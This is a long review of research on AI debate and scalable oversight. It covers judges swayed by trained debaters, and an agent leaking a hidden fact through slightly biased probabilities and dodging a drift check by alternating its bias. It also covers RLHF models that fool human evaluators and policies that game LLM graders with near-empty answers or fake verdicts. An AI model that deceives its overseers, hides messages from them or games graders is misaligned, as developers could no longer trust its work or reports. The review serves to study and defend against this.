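When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes involved many pairs of digits, but the lies that still succeeded in debate clustered on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. This is probably because the players could reveal only bright pixels. An 8 contains strokes that a 5 lacks, so the honest player needed to show a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright, which the rules did not allow. A dishonest debater free to choose its lie would choose these digits. This weakness came from a restriction on what the honest player could show, so a developer who tested only the judge would have missed it.

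The experiment is mildly encouraging evidence about manipulation. The liar searched directly for pixels that would mislead this judge, and an honest player with the same resources usually won. But the honest player won by searching for pixels that pushed the judge the other way. It did not expose the manipulation, because the network could not have understood a warning. The comparison with random pixels also mixes two effects, since half the pixels in a debate come from a player trying to show the true digit.

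### Language models as debaters

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests more closely whether Bob can protect the judge. The researchers trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, using a smaller, fixed model as the judge that determined rewards. In the baseline, Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct. In the debate version, Bob, who is the same model with a different prompt, writes a critique before the judge decides. Alice's reward is the share of eight verdicts in her favor, and Bob receives the rest. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

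Without Bob, Alice learned to corrupt the judge by inserting comments in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and often just repeated her steps. Her reward rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob present, her late solutions did not contain these tricks, and the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Slower learning may explain some of that extra time, because the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate.

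Debate raised Alice's best accuracy modestly, from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. With debate, accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is the greater practical benefit because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training the baseline.

Bob protected the judge from Alice, but he also benefited from the judge's tendency to favour long critiques. In preliminary runs with no length limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance. Kenton and colleagues conclude that hacking the judge is "the default outcome" of debate training unless developers restrict the players. Irving and colleagues had proposed short statements to counter a different threat. Length limits have the same drawback in both cases, because an honest critic may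 need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

Bob's sudden dominance is also the kind of early sign hoped for in the 2018 paper, since a developer can see a lopsided win rate without knowing any correct answers. The sign disappears if both debaters get better at manipulation at the same pace, which could easily happen when one model plays both sides.

Bob behaved worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its written response to under fifty words. He then relied mostly on bluffs, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely saying that she had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply made the judge more accurate again and raised her own accuracy almost to the level she reached with the stronger judge and no reply. But the extra round did not make the debaters honest, and Alice's replies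 used capital letters and accusations against Bob.

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that Bob could recognize that Alice was wrong and still fail to convince the judge. They froze Alice and trained Bob with the correct answers. He learned to classify her solutions well when rewarded for labeling them right or wrong, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing its first assessment.

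How much a debate helps depends on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% after reading a debate, whereas those who heard from a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. This is some evidence that the opponent matters. Results with AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be chance. These debaters had not been trained to win, so they put far less pressure on the judges than Kenton's did.

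### When one debater is stronger

Irving and colleagues assume that the debaters are about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. They suggest using the same model for both roles. Even so, obfuscated arguments can defeat an honest Bob who is as clever as Alice. The position a debater defends may also matter. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports the effect its title describes, which should favour honesty. But in pairwise comparisons, arguments against the model's own beliefs received higher quality ratings. The questions were subjective, so the experiments compare sincere with insincere arguments rather than true with false ones.

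*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped a weak judge only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic, which did not train alongside Alice, gave no better results than having no critic. They also cite conflicting work in which researchers selected the best of several outputs instead of training the debaters, and found that optimising the critic as well as the proposer added little.

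In a preliminary code-review experiment by Kraak, Lupi and Wilkes, a dishonest model about fifty times the size of both its opponent and the judge often persuaded the judge, and debate caught fewer planted flaws than a review by the smaller model alone. The sample contained only a few dozen flawed programs, and the models could not run the code to settle disagreements. The result shows what can happen when the debaters are badly mismatched, a situation the 2018 proposal is meant to rule out.

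Ruling out manipulation may be difficult. A developer who distrusts the strongest model might want a smaller, more trusted one to play Bob, but Bob may then be unable to follow what Alice is doing. If the strongest model plays both roles, the debaters are well matched, but the judge's protection depends on a model the developer distrusts, which may cooperate with its copy.

### Steering the judge while winning honestly

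So far Alice has manipulated the judge to win. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a debater who deserves to win but also uses the debate to achieve something else. In its example, the judge must decide whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. Many facts would prove this, and Alice chooses the ones that also suggest the damage came from neglected maintenance, though nobody asked the judge to consider the cause. Everything she says is accurate and the verdict is correct, so Bob has nothing to refute.

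Their framework, called strategic interactive oversight, treats a debate both as a check on a claim and as a channel through which the debaters communicate with the judge. An agent's overall objective is

*U* = Φ + λΨ

Here Φ is success at the task, which in a debate is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Ψ measures how far the agent achieves its hidden ("latent") goal, and λ is the weight it gives that goal. The threat, "task-admissible latent optimisation", is that the agent picks the strategy with the highest *U* among those that keep its expected task success above some acceptable level. Suppose one argument wins 90% of the time and scores 0 on the hidden goal, while another wins 89% of the time and scores 0.5. At λ = 0.1, the first is worth 0.90 to Alice and the second 0.94, so she uses the second in every debate and loses one more in a hundred as a result.

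Holland and colleagues prove their results for one hidden goal, revealing a yes-or-no fact that is not part of the question. They measure disclosure in bits, and one bit is enough to settle a question that began at even odds. Even honest work can disclose something. If Alice has to produce any unfair contract from an archive, and one of two offices wrote three quarters of the unfair ones, a random search will turn up one from that office 75% of the time. Her answer is correct whichever unfair contract she produces, but she can make the hint stronger or weaker by choosing where to search.

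The theorems concern the doubly-efficient protocol for judges who disagree. Alice states a probability at every step, and Bob aborts if his own estimate differs by 1/(2*d*) or more. An honest Alice estimates each probability by sampling. A scheming Alice adds Δ to every estimate if the hidden fact is true and subtracts Δ if it is false. As long as Δ is below 1/(16*d*), her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the plan ends in "yes". At *K* = 1, where *d* is 150, she can shift every estimate by up to 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, with almost no risk.

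Over *T* steps, the disclosure is at least proportional to

*h<sub>x</sub>* · min(1, Δ²*T*)

where *h<sub>x</sub>* is the initial uncertainty about the hidden fact, in bits. The bound grows in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the bias, until it levels off. Doubling the bias conveys the same amount in a quarter of the steps. Larger biases eventually cost Alice the debate, because Bob starts to notice them.

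Figures calculated here from the model show that the message builds up slowly. If every step is close to even odds and has a bias of 1/2,400, a reader who knows the unbiased probabilities can guess the hidden fact correctly 53% of the time after 10,000 steps, 80% after a million, and 98% after 5.8 million. Debate starts to save human effort only at about 20 million steps. A plan of that length could carry the whole message, provided that enough of its steps are matters of judgement, since mechanical steps have only one possible result and can't carry any of it.

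Aborting does not prevent the leak either. An average of *R* samples is always a multiple of 1/*R*. Adding or subtracting Δ usually produces a figure that is not, and the offset shows which of the two Alice did. If Bob disputes the step, the judge sees the exact figure, which can reveal the hidden fact by itself.

This result is about information, not influence. No human judge would notice a shift of 0.04 percentage points or change their mind because of it. The disclosure matters more if another AI reads the stored transcripts and knows what to look for. Holland and colleagues mention a different hidden goal, which their theorems do not cover, of moving the judge's beliefs towards a chosen target. That goal is closer to the bridge example and to manipulation in the ordinary sense.

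As a partial remedy, they also let Bob abort by claiming that Alice's figures have been biased in one direction over the last *W* steps. The judge then collects human answers on each of those steps and rejects Alice's claim if her figures differ from the answers by 1/(4*d*√*W*) or more on average, with overestimates and underestimates offsetting each other. Random errors tend to cancel over many steps while a constant bias does not, so a longer window reveals a smaller bias. If Alice's bias is at least 1/(*d*√*W*), she wins with probability at most 1/150. If her claim is true and her figures are unbiased, she wins with probability at least 3/5.

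The check requires far more answers from the judge than an ordinary dispute, which takes about 20 million. To catch a bias of 1/(16*d*), the largest that Alice can use with almost no penalty under the old rules, the window has to cover 256 steps. The judge needs 192*d*² ln(100*W*) answers for each step, which at *K* = 1 comes to about 44 million per step and 11 billion in all. Even then, Alice can use a slightly smaller bias and spread her message over a few more steps.

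She can also avoid the check without reducing the bias. Suppose she adds Δ on odd-numbered steps and subtracts it on even-numbered steps when the hidden fact is true, and does the reverse when it is false. Her deviations then cancel in any window of even length, but a reader who knows the pattern learns as much as before. This does not contradict Holland and colleagues' theorem, because they claim protection only against the constant bias they study.

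The check also uses the human answers as its standard, so figures that match manipulated answers show no drift. In the bridge example, she reports no inaccurate figures, because she steers only by choosing which true facts to mention.

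## How easily are human judges misled?

Any check that uses human answers as its standard is only as good as those answers. Experiments with human judges address two questions: how often people accept a wrong answer when nobody is trying to mislead them, and how much worse they do once the AI has been trained to win their approval. Experimenters often mix the two by telling an AI to argue for a wrong answer, which is a deliberate attempt to mislead the judge but doesn't involve training the AI to win the judge's approval.

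### Mistakes without an adversary

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers in Britain 48 questions each, covering contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants first estimated how likely each was to be correct. They then read an answer with reasons from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and adjusted their estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and estimated again. They knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Half the participants also received six suggestions from the same model about what to look up.

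The group with suggestions got 73% of the questions right, and the other group got 74%. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would have scored 75%, so about 16 hours of research per person produced no improvement. These totals do not show how many wrong answers people accepted. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, a participant who caught 30% of its wrong answers but rejected 10% of its right ones would gain nothing overall.

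Doing research also made participants more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Many participants wrote that they trusted the answer more because they had found nothing against it.

That reasoning can be sound in a single case. Suppose a participant is 75% confident in an answer, and a search turns up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Finding nothing should then raise the participant's confidence to 82%, and finding a contradiction should lower it to 43%. But average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall to 66%, because searches contradict wrong answers more often than right ones. In the study it rose, though with only twelve wrong answers, a few questions with misleading online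 sources could explain part of the rise. Experts also judged that only 39% of the model's suggestions attached to wrong answers would point a non-expert towards the truth.

An earlier experiment, reported in a longer version of the paper, gives a direct estimate of how often judges end up with a wrong answer when the model is wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people each discuss four questions with the older GPT-3.5. Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it, while the model alone scored 75%. Each person received one question on which the model's first answer was wrong. They reached the right answer on 72 of these 192 questions, so they failed on 62.5%. In 20 of the 72 successful conversations, the model itself had switched to the right answer, so those successes owed little to the judge. On the questions the model got right, participants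 answered wrongly about 18% of the time.

These results seem to conflict with a well-known positive result from 2022, when Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who consulted a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts for MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They found that participants did best when they sent the model no messages, and that those who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly.

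This pattern fits a simple strategy of answering when you know the answer and trusting the model when you don't. Someone who knows 30% of the answers, and trusts a model that is right 75% of the time on both familiar and unfamiliar questions, will score 82.5% without spotting any of the model's errors. This advantage over the model alone disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person can answer. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because people may also send more messages about harder questions. The explanation also doesn't account for the other half of the 2022 result. On questions about stories too long to read in the time allowed, participants had no such knowledge, and the number of messages was unrelated to success.

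Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which people working with AI did worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. When the AI was better than the people, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

A correct verdict does not prove that the judge found the error. In a companion paper, *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled five datasets of long solutions in areas from medicine to programming, with expert notes on the errors in the flawed ones. They asked AI models separately whether a solution was flawed and where the flaw was. Some test items are arguments that reach the right verdict on a computer program but misidentify its errors. For comparison, a human clinician attempted one of the medical datasets. The experiments with people in this section score only the verdict, so they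 probably overstate how well judges understand what they reject.

People also check work differently depending on who they think produced it. Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which teachers reviewed recommended grades, some of them wrong, that supposedly came from either an AI or a colleague. According to PsyPost, teachers corrected harsh grades less when they believed an AI had assigned them, and the resulting unfairness to students was 22% larger. The supposed source made no difference when grades were too generous.

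More accurate models could make such deference worse. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's argument that keeping reviewers vigilant becomes harder and more expensive as errors become rare. If reviewers research each answer for 20 minutes, they spend 80 minutes for every wrong answer in the pile when one in four is wrong, and 333 hours when one in a thousand is. Reviewers also need to be more precise. If a model is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who catches half of its errors improves overall accuracy only by rejecting fewer than about one in 200 of its right answers.

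### What training for approval adds

The best-known measurement bearing on the second question comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually improve a language model by training a second model to predict human ratings, then rewarding the first for high predicted ratings. Wen and colleagues had people judge answers that a model gave before and after it was trained this way. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long story was right, and they could consult the story and the model's argument. In the other, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

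Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest available tests, because collecting human ratings of programs would have been too expensive. In a pilot study, the students had mostly relied on a few simple tests, and this reward predicted their verdicts almost as well as one student's verdict predicted another's.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
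|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings collected for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general user preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the answers' accuracy barely improved. The last column, which covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, matters most for soundness. Before training, people accepted 30% to 47% of those wrong answers, and training raised that share by 18 to 24 points. Lack of effort doesn't explain the change, because the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

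The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent than the untrained model's, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all of the three to five tests a student wrote, whereas the untrained model's usually failed the first.

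Whether ordinary training would produce this effect is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the Evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" Valid?*, examined the code and found that the model was given only the first 482 tokens (word fragments) of each story during training, although the average story has about 5,000. The reward model was given none of the story. In most cases the model could not have worked out the right answer, and when they reran the original training, it answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. In terms of the inequality at the start of this reference, honest work could not raise the reward, so the model could only learn to persuade.

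When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose along with the reward. They retested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. Their rerun also doesn't show that the missing text caused the whole difference. When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower than with the full stories, but it didn't fall during training as it had in the original setup.

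Wen and colleagues reply that cutting texts short is common in practice, and that real reviewers can't check long documents either. This has some force, because a developer who wants oversight of work that people can't check may end up with a similarly uninformed reward. But cutting the texts short changes what the experiment shows. The evaluators did accept more wrong answers, but the cause may have been a training setup that didn't reward correct answers. The programming result is less affected, since only about 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if flaws of this kind explained most of the effect there.

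### Advisers and opponents

Most human experiments on debate compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half, and the judge can ask questions. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Julian Michael, 2024) summarises the first round of this work. Michael's own team hired half of New York University's debating team to argue about stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The judges couldn't read the story, but the debaters could show them verified quotations. Judges were significantly more accurate after debates than after consultancies, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), reviewing this literature in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that many of the errors in consultancy arose because the adviser withheld the relevant evidence.

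In early 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues obtained the same ranking with AI debaters. Judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, but less accurate as the advisers improved. Michael is cautious about the second trend because the AI judge in those tests believed the adviser about 90% of the time. Later that year Zachary Kenton led a study at Google DeepMind that replaced the human judges with weaker language models and added tasks where the debaters had no hidden text to quote from. On those tasks, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer directly, so its early success may have depended on the quotations.

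Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges on COVID-19, a subject on which people already hold strong opinions. They asked 68 judges, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about the disease, whether specific claims about it were true. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the single adviser. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the adviser.

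The average for the single adviser conceals two large effects in opposite directions. The last column here is calculated from the published counts.

| | Judges who started right: final accuracy | Judges who started wrong: final accuracy | All judges, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser argues for the truth | 89.6% | 74.7% | 61.9% → 83.9% |
| Adviser argues for the falsehood | 49.3% | 18.9% | 60.9% → 37.4% |

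A truthful adviser persuaded three quarters of the judges who disagreed with it, and an untruthful one persuaded only half. But half is a lot for an adviser that nobody had trained to persuade. The share of judges holding the false view rose from 39% to 63%, about as much as Wen and colleagues measured after training.

When a false adviser contradicted judges who had started with the right answer, 60% of those with mainstream views gave it up, compared with 39% of sceptics. The judges with better general beliefs were therefore easier to mislead, whereas the usual worry about belief bias is that judges won't change their minds. Mainstream judges abandoned a right answer in 8.6% of all debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of all sessions with a single adviser.

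For the debate study in the previous section, Carro and colleagues deliberately recruited about half of their judges from people with a false belief about the topic, which explains why the judges' accuracy was below chance before the debate. After a debate, more than 40% of their verdicts were still wrong.

### Changing opinions and changing verdicts

Studies of political persuasion have far larger samples than any debate experiment. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people interact with 19 language models on 707 political issues. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changes to the prompt up to 27%. Both had larger effects than tailoring arguments to the individual or using a larger model. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that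 the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Earlier studies found that conversations with AI can shift attitudes by ten percentage points or more. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also measured behaviour, such as whether people donated a bonus or worked at a clicking task to raise money, and found sizeable effects on political behaviour.

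People can change their opinion without reaching a wrong verdict. Most political questions have no agreed correct answer, so a ten-point shift could be a move towards a better-informed view. A verdict is also a yes-or-no decision, so the same shift matters more on close questions. A judge who moves from 30% to 40% confidence in a false claim still rejects it, while one who moves from 45% to 55% accepts it. Participants in these studies also usually hear from one AI with no opponent, and nobody pays them for being right.

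Some protocols tolerate much smaller shifts in judges' answers than a yes-or-no decision does. In the debate protocol for judges who disagree, a ten-percentage-point shift in the share of people answering "yes" would be at least sixty times the permitted margin.

The finding about factual accuracy is more directly relevant to human oversight. It shows that optimising a model to win people's agreement can make its claims less accurate, and it does not depend on the training setup that Chandna and colleagues criticised. It does not show how many of the false claims people would have caught if they had been asked to look for errors.

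### Where the remaining mistakes collect

Training on human approval might change which errors remain as well as how many. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues this about plans to have AI agents do alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. The paper focuses on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An example is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a larger one.

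The argument holds even if the AI has no bad intentions. Training makes the errors that reviewers notice rarer, because reviewers penalise them. It doesn't discourage the errors they miss, which earn the same reward as correct work. After enough training, most of the remaining errors are therefore ones that reviewers miss.

Suppose 10% of a model's reports contain an obvious error, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and another 2% contain a subtle error, which they catch 10% of the time. Training then removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it.

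| | Before training | Errors removed | Half of the removed obvious errors become subtle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with an error | 12% | 2.8% | 7.3% |
| Reports with an error that reviewers catch | 9.2% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Reports with an error that reviewers miss | 2.8% | 1.7% | 5.8% |
| Share of errors that reviewers miss | 23% | 61% | 79% |

In the middle column, reviewers miss a much larger share of the errors, but fewer errors go undetected than before. So concentration alone is compatible with better and safer work. The last column shows the dangerous case, in which the model learns to hide some errors instead of avoiding them. Undetected errors double, while the number that reviewers catch falls by more than 80%. A developer who saw only the caught errors could hardly tell these two outcomes apart.

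Wen and colleagues' model became more convincing without becoming more accurate, which resembles the last column. In the rerun with full stories, accuracy rose with the reward, as in the middle column. Which outcome a developer gets probably depends on whether the model can get more reward by doing the task better. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to be difficult in alignment research, because nobody can safely release a possibly dangerous system to find out whether the safety assessment was right.

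They give further reasons why reviewers might miss an AI's errors. Some errors may not resemble human mistakes. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", showing the model under test that it is being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. Copies of one model may also repeat the same error across many papers, so that ten studies seem to confirm one another when they all share one false assumption.

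Bowkis and colleagues doubt that selecting and training judges, or designing better interfaces for them, will be enough, because human judgement is "fundamentally limited". The experiments on instructions and incentives mostly support this view. In Recchia and colleagues' earlier experiment, participants received advice on how to cross-examine the model and still scored below the model, and offering a bonus had no significant effect. In the larger study, the researchers rewrote the instructions for the last 39 participants and added $15 for each correct answer. The group with research suggestions then scored 75% instead of 72%, but the group without them stayed at 74%. "Cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a problem before they rely on the AI, has had better results. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which it reduced overreliance more than explanations did.

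Breaking the work into smaller pieces helps only if people can judge the pieces. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment from 2020 in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Hearing both sides has worked better. In the earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half of the participants read arguments for both answers before talking to the model. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher, but they did better on the questions where the model was wrong, which are the ones that matter for soundness. This finding was exploratory and needs to be replicated.

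Pooling several judges' answers also helped in the experiments of Carro and colleagues. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, and votes weighted by confidence improved from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges brought no further improvement. Voting corrects errors that differ from person to person, but optimising against human judges favours errors that most people share. If 70% of people fall for an argument, a majority of three independent judges will fall for it 78% of the time.

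Judges' confidence is also an unreliable guide to whether they are right. Carro and colleagues found that verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all verdicts, but only 28% of verdicts met that threshold. A developer could use only the confident verdicts as training rewards. In Wen and colleagues' story task, however, training increased the number of wrong answers that evaluators accepted with complete confidence, so a filter of this kind would have let more wrong answers through.

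The strongest evidence against Bowkis and colleagues is Khan and colleagues' finding that judges became more accurate as debaters became better at winning. In that study, optimising for the judge's approval favoured the truth. But Khan and colleagues improved their debaters through prompting and similar methods that don't change the model itself, and the debaters could settle disputes with verified quotations. Rahman's and Carro's debaters weren't trained to win either, while Wen and colleagues trained their model but gave the evaluators no opposing debater. A direct test would train debaters on human verdicts, or on a model's predictions of them, and count how many wrong answers new judges accept before and after the training. It would also need a subject where neither side can settle the question by quoting a passage.

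## When does training teach a model to fool an automated judge instead of solving the task?

One small training run by Lyu and colleagues needed 76,800 verdicts. Collecting that many from people is expensive, so developers often have a language model judge the answers instead. Such a judge can have many weaknesses, but a weakness affects training only when the policy produces an answer that exploits it and the judge rewards that answer.

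### How a verdict becomes a reward

In the simplest setup, the judge receives a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and replies yes or no. The policy gets a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The judge only has to decide whether the response reaches the same answer as the reference, without solving the problem itself.

A simple program can often make that comparison. But *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that such programs reject an average of 14% of correct mathematical answers, for instance because one answer is in degrees and the other in radians, and more than 40% of correct answers to general science questions. Huang and colleagues then had a small language model re-examine every answer the program rejected, which raised the trained policy's average score on mathematics tests from 55.0 to 57.3. The drawback is that an empty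 answer always fails the program's check, so it always reaches the language model. For essays or medical advice, there is usually no reference answer, so the judge scores the response directly or checks it against a list of criteria, called a rubric.

Most of the experiments below use a training algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem, the model being trained writes a group of answers, often eight, and the judge scores them all. GRPO then updates the model to make answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

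### Near-empty answers that pass

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered one such exploit by accident while training a model with 7 billion parameters against a judge ten times its size. During training, the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other problems, 94% of its outputs were just the same two-word phrase, the kind people write before they start to reason. The judge marked about 90% of the outputs correct.

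They then tried ten near-empty answers on twelve judges, using about 18,000 questions from five collections. Four were blank or a single punctuation mark, and six were "reasoning openers", which announce a solution without giving one. The table compares the results with each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a public test that uses ordinary answers.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Near-empty answers accepted, average | Highest rate for one answer on one collection |
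|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Omni-Judge | 80.2% | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| General-Verifier | 67.7% | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
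| Same, with added empty answers | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with added empty answers | 95.2% | 0.8% | 5.4% |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o are about equally accurate at judging ordinary answers, but Qwen accepted near-empty answers more than four times as often. Acceptance rates also vary by type of question, which an average doesn't show. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted less than 1% of near-empty answers on one collection of general questions, but 28% on competition mathematics.

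Newer models do better, though not uniformly. Lyu and colleagues tested 14 exploits on two models from 2026. One, the model that accepts a single punctuation mark on most problems, rejects nearly everything else. The other accepted each exploit on at most 1.5% of problems.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the problem themselves, see that their own answer matches the reference, and approve without properly considering the response. In support of this explanation, removing the question from the judge's prompt lowered Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school mathematics and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder problems. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended reasoning questions, where the judge may need the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing. Huang and colleagues gave general-purpose judges no question, which probably also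 explains why the same model accepted only 1.2% of a different set of exploits in their tests.

Other simple remedies worked less well. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9%, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. A list of banned phrases would miss too much. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million words and short sentences for ones similar to the known openers and tried six on GPT-4o, which accepted one of them on half of the grade-school problems.

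Retraining the judge was much more effective. Zhao and colleagues had a model solve 20,000 problems and kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually just restates the task. They labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary graded answers. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the mixture accepted near-empty answers 0.1% of the time.

Most of this improvement came from the ordinary graded answers, since training on those alone had already cut the average from 12.6% to 1.1%. The added fragments mainly helped with the worst cases. None of the ten test answers appeared in the fragments, so the judge did not simply memorise them. But the openers closely resemble the fragments, and the test used a fixed list of answers. During reinforcement learning, any other empty answer that the judge accepts would also earn a reward.

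### Which exploit takes hold first

A test of the judge alone does not show which of its weaknesses a policy will exploit. Lyu and colleagues predict this from what they call exposure, the number of rewarded exploits that the starting policy would produce in one training step:

exposure = *N* × *p* × FPR

*N* is the number of responses per step. The propensity *p* is the share of the starting policy's responses that use the exploit, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate on those responses. With 256 responses per step, a propensity of 4% and a false-positive rate of 60%, the exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.6, or about 6 rewarded exploits per step. An exploit that the judge accepts 90% of the time but that appears in only 0.3% of the policy's responses has an exposure of about 0.7. The common exploit is therefore rewarded about nine times as often, even though the judge is more vulnerable to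 the rarer one.

To test the prediction, Lyu and colleagues had to make exploits more common, because their policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never produced any. They took 2,000 of the model's own correct answers, replaced some of them with exploits from 14 families, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting set. The exploits included lone symbols, gibberish, fake system notices, verdicts in the judge's format and bare claims that the answer is right.

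The researchers made three versions of the policy. In each version, some exploit families each made up 0.3% of the examples, others 1.2% and the rest 4%. These shares rotated across the versions so that every family had each share once. How often the policy produced an exploit therefore did not depend on how readily the judge accepted it. In ordinary training the two could be correlated, for example if a judge favours a format that the policy already uses often.

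Lyu and colleagues carried out 36 main runs. Twenty-four of them tested each of four judges on hard and easy problems with the three versions of the policy. Another nine used three other judges on hard problems, and three were controls without planted exploits. The researchers counted an exploit as having taken hold once the share of test answers that used it, were wrong and still passed had risen by five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

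In all 12 runs where that happened, the first exploit to take hold had the highest exposure. It had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of them and the highest propensity in only 2, and in 5 it had neither.

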